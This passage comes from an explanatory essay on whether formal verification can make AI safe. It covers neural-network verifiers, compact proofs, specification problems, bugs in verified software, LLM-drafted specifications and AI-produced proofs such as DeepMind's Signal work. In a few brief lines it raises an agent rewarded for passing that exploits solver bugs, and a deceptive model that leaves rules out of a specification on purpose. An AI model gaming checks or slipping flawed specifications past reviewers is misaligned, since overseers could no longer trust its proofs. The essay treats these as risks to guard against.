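1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0.5 and 0.9.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged.
4. The output is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

In fact, both units always pass their input on, so *x*₁ cancels and the output is 2*x*₂, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. The network would therefore obey a rule that the output must never exceed 0.7, but interval arithmetic can't prove this because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same *x*₁. For the output to reach 0.8, *x*₁ would have to be 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second.

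A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem. If it handles *x*₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the upper limit is 0.7 in each half, which proves the rule. With four pieces, the limit falls to 0.65. Splitting the range of every input soon becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

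The best verifiers therefore track how each unit depends on the inputs, which in this example would give the exact range at once, and split only where the limits are still too loose. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods based on such approximations can make "stupid mistakes" but reports that they work well in practice. It also discusses theoretical results suggesting that a network can be replaced by a near-copy for which interval arithmetic is precise enough. Such a copy seems to be what Omohundro's approach needs, but its size is likely to grow exponentially.

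### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025, on 25 sets of problems. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers, and the number of sets rose to 30. According to Ladner and colleagues, the smallest network in 2026 had about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest about 138 million. The table shows some of the properties that the verifiers tried to prove or refute.

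| Type of network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within set limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
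| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. But the organisers and competitors choose problems that suit current verifiers, and a basic verifier entered as a baseline settled 46% of them. The designers of the vision transformer problems kept those networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

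The properties that can be proved get weaker as networks get larger. For networks with a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs, proved rules can cover the whole range of operation. The robot vision networks are up to several thousand times larger. A proof about one of them covers a single view and camera movements smaller than the width of a hair, but a robot that drives around a building needs proofs covering a great many more views.

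Even these local properties can take too much computation to prove or disprove. Kaulen, who helped organise the competition, trained networks with methods that make them easier to verify but somewhat less accurate, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems. About 5% ran out of time. In one task, the networks classified images into ten categories, and each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. On this task, 6.6% of problems timed out for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. The standard network classified 84% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable under these changes for only 66%.

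Frontier developers mostly keep the size of their models secret, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. The competition had already included that network in 2022. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close a gap of this size when the worst-case verification time grows exponentially.

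The competition's sentence classifiers are its closest match to the invoice agent. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then labels the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the small network. For each sentence, the designers generated many rewordings and drew a box around the resulting points, and the verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof doesn't cover wordings that land outside the box. The firm could build a fraud filter this way, but it would have to trust the language model to map forgeries to points inside the verified boxes.

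The proofs also depend on the verifier's code and assumptions being correct. Eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, mainly because of a late bug. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a property that holds only narrowly in the proof may fail on an actual chip. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do.

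### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers, but training often makes them follow a pattern. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses that understanding to shorten proofs.

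Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,000 parameters each, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and the researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on this accuracy. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them and get the exact figure. Testing every input is impossible for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, because there would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

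Gross and colleagues found that the models use a simple method. Each model gives larger numbers much more weight (50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49) and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts has to check only the sequences with at most three different numbers, and can reason from those to the rest. They devised 102 such proof strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use.

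| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's overall structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| One of the shortest proofs, with a cruder treatment of the leftovers | about 2 million | almost 0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantees in the later rows are much weaker because an explanation never covers everything in the weights. What it leaves out looks like random noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the leftover parts could combine. These parts hardly affect the model's real accuracy, but the worst-case error grows with each component until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Interval arithmetic has the same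 weakness, since it lets *x*₁ take two values at once. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle to larger proofs.

A lower bound on average accuracy is also a weak guarantee. A proof that the invoice agent is right at least 95.3% of the time would still allow 94 wrong payments a month. A proof that it makes at most one mistake in a million would have to lose almost nothing to noise, even though the model has far more components where noise can build up.

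The method may be more useful for judging explanations. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it. Researchers could then use these scores to support their claims about how a network works.

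### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, handles the leftover noise differently. It assumes that the unexplained parts are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, rather than assuming the worst about how they combine. It calls the result a heuristic explanation, which gives an estimate of how a network behaves and can be revised as people notice connections between its parts.

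Suppose all values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the tiny network's input ranges are equally likely. Interval arithmetic can't rule out an output above 0.7. Treating the two units as unrelated gives an estimated chance of about one in 400, which is wrong but much more informative than the interval. If one also accounts for *x*₁ appearing in both units and cancelling, the estimate drops to zero, which is correct.

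A heuristic explanation could help with failures that testing can't find. A firm might use one to estimate, from the network's structure, how often its agent will misdirect a payment, without waiting for that to happen. But the estimate can be too low if two parts of the network fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and nobody has noticed the connection. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well people have searched for such connections.

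Results so far are modest. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, two of the center's researchers, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular very rare outputs. They tested two types of method. One extrapolated from the models' internal activity, much as a heuristic explanation would. The other searched for inputs that caused the rare output and corrected the estimate for having searched. Both did better than random sampling, and the search methods did best. In January 2026, the center published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge to other researchers, because it couldn't yet fully explain many of them.

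## Can anyone write down what a system must not do?

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a rule to prove. The firm most wants its agent never to pay a fraudulent invoice, but nobody knows how to state that rule formally. Whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on facts that aren't in it. A consultant's bill for 40 hours is honest if she worked 40 hours and fraudulent if she knowingly added ten. The document looks the same either way, so if the agent sees nothing else, no rule about its inputs and outputs can distinguish the two cases.

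To do so, a rule would need a world model that covers what the consultant did that month. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write such rules and models well enough for a proof to provide much assurance.

### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

Andrew Dickson set out this objection at length in 2024, in response to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. He argues that a proof works on symbols that follow a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body precisely enough to calculate what would happen to it. Developers can prove things about a simplified model, but in his view those proofs give them only estimates about the world.

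One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what a virus built from it would do inside a person over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also need starting data that no one can yet collect. A project at Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map fills 1.4 petabytes.

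Drones are another example. No manufacturer sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash or hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Dickson infers that nobody knows how to produce one. The closest example he finds is the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the code, but they proved nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

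Drones may lack proofs partly because proofs take a lot of work to produce. Producing them could become easier, but that wouldn't provide a model of gusts, birds and pedestrians.

Omohundro replies that physicists do have complete laws for everything people ordinarily encounter, namely the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. He may well be right, but solving those equations directly for a glass of water is far beyond any computer. Engineers instead use separate approximations for fluids, solids and circuits, and rely on experiments to learn where each one holds. The drone's designers lack a model they can compute and whose errors they can bound, and better fundamental physics won't give them one.

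Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a library that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs, and says he likes formal verification. But he points out gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the program, so someone who proves that an AI is safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

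But moving a problem is worthwhile if doing so makes it smaller. The firm can't examine everything its agent might do, but it can check in an afternoon whether the spending gate is the agent's only route to the bank. Hatfield-Dodds is more convincing about the DNA synthesiser, where the world model would have to be vastly more complicated than the machine. Scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

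### Doing the job and harming nothing else

In the discussion that followed Dickson's argument, one participant pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a program does what its owner wants than to prove that it harms nothing else. To prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, one needs a description of the program and the motors. But to prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server, one would need the code of every server the program might contact. Such proofs are hard even for software, whose behaviour people can in principle know exactly, and harder still for living things.

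The invoice agent has the same problem on a small scale. When it pays a bill, it emails the supplier a payment notice. The firm can prove that every notice follows a fixed format, but not that a notice will never crash a supplier's accounting program.

### An older version of the dispute

Computer scientists argued about this long before anyone proposed to verify AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that proofs would never be as important in software as they are in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it in their own work, whereas hardly anyone wants to read a long proof about a payroll program. Real programs also keep changing, and their specifications are complicated. An earlier version of the paper opened with a question from the logician J. Barkley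 Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition to replace a vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same.

Proof assistants have since removed much of the reason to worry about unread proofs, because a small program can check every step. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that people develop proofs and programs socially, but see no conflict with formal verification. No one can settle Rosser's question with a proof assistant, though, because one side of his comparison exists only in people's heads.

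Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems, replied to the 1979 paper in a letter to the editor. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the field's most naive supporters wanted, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

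In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer drew a distinction very close to Dickson's. A program can be a mathematical object that we can prove things about, or a set of instructions that makes a physical machine do something. We have to observe the machine to learn what it then does. Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument doesn't show how often verified programs fail in practice, or why.

### Where verified software breaks

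Two studies looked for such failures. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a specified sense. The researchers read the code, interfered with the network and the disks, and found 16 bugs.

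| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | If the network delivered an old update twice, it could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
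| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The proved protocols are notoriously hard to get right. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 in the protocols. They warn against comparing bug totals between verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones were much larger and had far more users. But they say proof should help, because a proved component can break its rule only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that happens to hide the first.

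The specification bug in the table is especially relevant to the invoice agent. IronFleet's code discarded repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. A payment system built on the altered program could have paid a bill twice. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about whether the consistency property they had proved requires each request to be carried out only once.

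The other study tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

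One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced wrong code in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. One of these could make a program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. They found no bugs in the proved stages after six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the corresponding stages of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

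These results count against the idea that proofs about models reveal little about real software. Both groups searched hard in the proved parts and found no bugs. The failures were in the specifications, the descriptions of networks and chips, the verification tools, and the code that nobody had proved. In the three distributed systems, the parts with bugs were only a few hundred lines each, short enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that find 13 of the 16 bugs.

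The results are less reassuring for AI. Networks and processors come with manuals, and a committee had already written down what C programs mean, but experts still left things out. The invoice agent's surroundings include suppliers, clerks and fraudsters, and nobody has written down how they behave. If the specification depends on what these people do, most of the system lies outside the part that proof made reliable.

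### Rules narrow enough to state

Supporters of verification reply that nobody has to formalise "harm". Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That proof requires a list of forbidden sequences and a program that compares each order with the list, but no simulation of the human body. So Dickson's calculation about cells refutes a more ambitious proposal, which is to prove that any given sequence is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to that proposal when they discuss keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set limit.

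It is easy to prove that a system follows the narrow rule, but the rule leaves gaps. It doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and it may miss a virus that someone orders in pieces, as researchers did when they built a horsepox virus from synthesised fragments. A better rule would forbid the fragments too, but many harmless organisms share short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. Biologists would have to decide how short a match should count, because that can't be settled by proof.

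The firm could replace "never pay a fraudulent invoice" with three rules that a program can check. The gate releases a payment only if the invoice matches an open purchase order, someone other than the person who placed the order has recorded the delivery, and the bank account is on the approved list. Suppose 20 fraudulent invoices arrive. Twelve have no purchase order and five ask for payment to a new account, so the gate stops 17. The other three meet all the rules, so the gate pays them and the proof remains valid. They come from real suppliers who deliver less than they bill for, with the help of someone in the warehouse who signs for the full amount.

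Stopping 17 out of 20 with certainty is very useful, but the firm has proved that it follows a procedure, not that it avoids fraud. To estimate how much fraud the procedure misses, the firm has to audit a sample of deliveries, so it relies again on the statistics of testing.

### Changing the surroundings to fit the model

Engineers can also alter a system or its surroundings until a simple model is accurate. IronFleet is a small example. Network packets have a maximum size, and messages that exceeded it caused crashes in Verdi. IronFleet's developers limited how much data the system could hold, which let them prove that every message would fit. Their system could do less, but they no longer had to describe what happens to oversized messages. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the code that connects IronFleet to the network, and IronFleet had the fewest unproved parts of the three systems.

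The firm could do something similar by accepting invoices only through a portal where each supplier signs them with a cryptographic key. A program could then check the statement "This invoice comes from the supplier", provided that the supplier has kept its key secret. This would stop most forgeries, but not the dishonest consultant, who would sign her inflated bill with her own key. Some small suppliers would also refuse to use the portal, and the firm would have to either drop them or keep a second, less secure route.

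This approach suits warehouses, payment systems and data centres, where one organisation controls the surroundings. It works poorly for a general assistant, because people want one that can handle email and websites as they are. Dickson adds that someone has to check that the physical machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered parts. A buyer who uses an AI system over the internet can't do this, because they can't see the machine.

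### Refusing when in doubt

A specification can be deliberately overcautious. If the firm can define a smaller set of payments that are almost certainly honest, it can send everything else to a clerk and doesn't need an exact definition of fraud. Most mistakes then take up the clerk's time instead of losing the firm money. If 8% of honest invoices fail one of the three rules because of typing errors and late paperwork, the clerk has 160 extra invoices to check each month. At five minutes each, that takes about 13 hours, which most firms would accept.

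When people disagree about what a rule should say, a developer can keep several versions and let the system act only when all of them permit it. The firm might treat an invoice as a possible duplicate if it has the same number as an earlier one from that supplier, is for the same amount within 45 days, or bills for the same line of a purchase order. The second version catches a bill that a supplier resends under a new number, which the firm's original rule missed, but it also flags the office rent every month because the amount is the same. The firm could add an exception for rent, but a fraudster could then try to disguise a false bill as rent.

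This is the same idea as requiring a guarantee to hold in every plausible world model, and it fails in the same way if the correct version isn't among the candidates. It also works only when refusing is safe and loses little of value. A synthesiser that makes only sequences known to be harmless would be useless to a laboratory designing new proteins. If the firm's agent also negotiated prices with suppliers, almost any sentence it wrote could mislead someone. A rule cautious enough to prevent that would limit the agent to a few fixed phrases and remove the benefit of using a language model.

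### When AI writes the specification

Writing formal rules takes skill and time, so developers increasingly ask language models to draft them. A verifier can't tell whether a draft is good. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier will accept even an empty specification, because every program satisfies a rule that requires nothing. The paper gives an example of a faulty draft for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. The draft was too weak because it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, which would have allowed turning "a" into "Q". It was also too strict because it excluded inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly.

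The firm's original rule against paying the same invoice number twice also has both faults. It misses resent bills, and it is too strict because two suppliers can each send an invoice numbered 1001.

Several groups have measured how often such errors occur. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked them to write a formal specification of each. They turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects answers, then ran it on the contests' own tests and on cases that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open models got between 21.5% and 25.5%.

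Many of the errors weren't due to the difficulty of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which OpenAI's model had written a wrong specification and asked it for an ordinary program instead. It solved 153 of them. Tests that checked only whether a specification accepted valid inputs and answers would have missed many errors, and the model would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%.

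*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder and more realistic situation, in which the program may itself be wrong. Three models received a description of what a program should do, together with the program, and had to write a specification. In 903 cases the program contained a mistake, which the models weren't told about. A good specification would make verification fail and so expose the mistake. Each model produced one for only about a quarter of these programs.

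Most of the bad specifications also made verification fail, but for the wrong reasons, so they gave a false alarm about the requirement and missed the real fault. The dangerous ones let a faulty program pass, which happened for 33 to 83 of the 903 programs (4% to 9%), depending on the model. In more than half of these cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. For example, if the spending gate's programmer forgets to reject negative amounts, a model that reads the code may write that the gate's running total must never exceed the limit. The faulty gate satisfies that rule even when the agent overspends.

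The low success rate in this study needs some qualification. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode and gave each model only one attempt in the main test. Their automated check also couldn't classify a third of the answers from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, so that model's real score may be well above the measured 26%. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents use tools and revise their work, and showed them no faulty program. But when Wang and colleagues let the models revise their drafts using the verifier's feedback, the overall success rate on faulty programs rose only from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse, perhaps because further changes brought the specification closer to the faulty code.

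Even the higher scores are too low for unreviewed use. If the firm needed 20 rules and a model had an independent 77.8% chance of getting each one right, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. The firm's rules may be simpler than contest problems, but they don't come with ready-made tests.

### Reviewing the drafts

Reviewing the specifications helps, but less than one might hope. When Agarwal and colleagues asked OpenAI's model to judge its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191. If a reviewer misses a quarter of the errors and the firm fixes the rest, the firm's chance of having 20 correct rules rises to about 31%.

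Human experts miss errors too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

Testing a specification catches many errors that reading it doesn't. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared AI-written specifications for 110 programs with experts' solutions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three specifications on different attempts: one too weak, one too strict and one correct. The program passed verification against all three, and only the tests revealed the difference. The method includes false statements about the program's results, which should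 be impossible to prove under a good specification. If the verifier accepts one, the specification needs to be revised.

Fonseca and colleagues also recommend damaging the program. The firm could delete the gate's check for negative amounts and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification never required the check. The firm could also run its payment rules on past invoices, including every known fraud, and look at each case where a rule gives the wrong answer. These tests can't include a kind of fraud nobody has thought of, but the firm has only a few short rules to test.

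People still have to decide what the right answer is in each test case. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, an untrusted AI can write code and proofs because a small checker rejects the bad ones. No such checker exists for the specification, so a model that drafts it has to be trusted unless somebody independently reviews its work. The model might leave out a rule by accident, or on purpose if it is deceptive, and every later proof would still be valid.

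## Is AI making proofs cheap enough to keep pace?

Even a perfect specification is no use to a developer who lacks the resources to prove that a program meets it, and until recently hardly anyone had them. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls what every other program on a machine may do). Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct had taken about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. Eleven of those person-years went into the proof itself and nine into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, so the proof alone took five times as much work.

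CompCert, the C compiler whose proved stages withstood six processor-years of random testing, took less labour. Xavier Leroy, its main developer, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. Press accounts tend to confuse person-years with years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, seL4 took twenty years to prove and CompCert six. The seL4 team finished in about four years, and the twenty are person-years. The six for CompCert are probably person-years too, for a later and larger version.

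At a rate of eleven person-years per 8,700 lines, verifying a million-line program would take more than 1,200 person-years. If verification still took that much work, it could not meet premise 4's requirement that it advance as fast as capability.

### Signal's encryption in four weeks

The most striking evidence that proofs have become easier to produce is the work on Signal. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November that AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system of cooperating AI agents, had verified the messenger's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Because the proof is about the compiled program rather than its source code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

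People and agents divided the work roughly as follows, according to Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026):

1. People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as writing specifications, working on proofs and coordinating the others.
2. Agents described the machine in Lean. They defined what each instruction of an AArch64 processor (the type in most phones) does, how memory and system calls work, and how Linux runs a program.
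3. People and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million with whether the compiled program carries it out correctly.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

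If "codebase" here means the Lean code, that 1% is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the 26,000 trusted lines that the proofs depend on.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorems show that messages between two people stay confidential and authentic against an attacker with ordinary computers. They also show forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a device's current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that the conversation becomes safe again after the attacker loses access. The theorems assume that the attacker can do any feasible calculation and that the underlying ciphers are sound.

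A separate proof covers an attacker who records the opening handshake today and gets a quantum computer later. The proof is symbolic, so it treats encryption as a box that only the right key opens. Such a proof can reveal flaws in the order and content of messages, but it can't measure how hard the encryption is to break.

To test the method, the team put two bugs that Signal had fixed long before back into copies of the program. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is stronger evidence of a flaw than a failure to prove the program secure, which could also happen because the agents gave up. The proofs also show that the specifications weren't so weak that any program would satisfy them. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known, and DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

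### What four weeks bought

The compiled program was a harness, a small command-line program linked to libsignal, not the Signal app. The proofs cover only one-to-one sessions and leave out key generation, so a phone that generated predictable keys could expose every message without contradicting any of the theorems. Tom's Hardware points out that the proofs also would not catch code added to the app to copy messages before encrypting them.

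The work took four weeks of calendar time, whereas the seL4 figure measures labour. Thirteen people working for four weeks make up one person-year, not including computing costs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that DeepMind did the work for free and didn't disclose its cost.

The team also had a head start from earlier verification of parts of Signal's code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes some of that work, in which the company helped Signal's engineers set up a verification pipeline while they were still writing a new part of the protocol. Kohli and Chaudhuri say that a task like theirs has historically taken expert teams years. That is plausible, and the team probably saved a lot of time, but nobody outside Google can calculate how much.

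### Code that engineers had already written

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, gives a better idea of how the effort of proving code correct has changed, because one team used similar tools before and after AI agents became good at proofs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of the library that Microsoft's engineers had written in Rust, a programming language that strictly controls how programs use memory. Those controls allow a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into simple mathematical functions in Lean. Agents then prove that the functions match a specification, and Lean checks the proofs.

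One of their examples is a function that finds the remainder when a number is divided by 3,329. To save time, it multiplies and shifts binary digits instead of dividing. The theorem is that for any input below 6,658, the function doesn't crash and returns the right remainder. The proof for any function that uses this one must then show that it supplies a number in that range. Thousands of small results like this combine into a proof about a whole encryption method.

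By September 2026, the project had 237,000 lines of Lean covering 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust (the equivalent ratio for seL4 was 23). The researchers also found minor flaws in deployed code. Early on, they spent about six months verifying one layer of a single encryption method. Now an agent takes about a week to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm, and people take a few days to review it. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools improved at the same time as the agents. The two jobs also differ in difficulty, but a change from months to days is large enough to matter despite both caveats.

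Agents also repair proofs when the code changes. De Millo et al. argued in 1979 that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up, which was a serious objection when every change took weeks of expert work. In slides from June 2026, the non-profit that develops the Lean proof assistant quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean, 2026).

The SymCrypt proofs still rest on more assumptions than the Signal proofs do. They assume that the Rust compiler, Aeneas and the tool that prepares its input are all correct. They also rely on descriptions of special processor instructions, which the researchers transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks, which let an attacker learn a key by measuring how long a calculation takes, and Microsoft uses tests to look for those.

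The estimated saving was more modest in a smaller project. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use a piece of data after another part of the program has taken it over or changed it. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, about four times as fast as the five to six months estimated for the work without AI. Anthropic's Claude did routine cases and repaired broken proofs. Sergey had to supply the new ideas, and working out how to reason about calls between functions took two days. He used models from around the start of 2026, and the estimate of five to six months is a guess, since nobody did the proof without AI.

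### Checking the checkers

Many verification tools rely on a solver instead of producing a proof that Lean or Isabelle can check. To test whether a program follows a rule, they give the solver a logic problem whose solutions are the inputs that make the program break the rule. If the solver reports no solution, the tool accepts the program. A bug in the solver can therefore let a faulty program pass, and an agent rewarded for passing has a reason to find such bugs.

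Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build programs that check the solvers' work. Each answer has to come with a certificate, a list of steps that a simple program can follow. Suppose a puzzle requires all four of these statements to be true:

(1) *x* or *y*  
(2) *x* or not *y*  
(3) not *x* or *y*  
(4) not *x* or not *y*

If *x* is false, (1) makes *y* true and (2) then fails, so *x* must be true. But if *x* is true, (3) makes *y* true and (4) fails. The certificate is those two steps. The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be small enough to verify.

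AI wrote every line of code and proof, and people reviewed only the specifications. For most types of certificate, the agents built one checker in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 software packages, and accepted 15,662 proofs from a different type of solver. The packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so other people's code may be harder. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Many verification tools rely on one of those solvers, z3, which sometimes reported that a puzzle had no solution when it did.

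The most instructive failure was in the project's own code. Philipp deliberately swapped the commands a checker runs when it accepts or rejects a certificate. The altered checker printed "verified" every time it rejected one, but it still passed verification because the specification didn't cover which message the program printed. Philipp then extended the specification to cover the message. In a later series of attacks, the verified checkers stopped every attempt, but the tools meant to make the agents follow the rules failed in six places and had to be fixed.

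### Proofs for about a dollar each

Benchmarks show how far the price of a single proof has fallen. VeriSoftBench tests whether a model can prove 500 theorems about software, taken from real projects with their proofs removed. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran several coding agents on 100 of these theorems, with and without a framework that provides search tools and has a second agent review each proof. The table shows some of the results.

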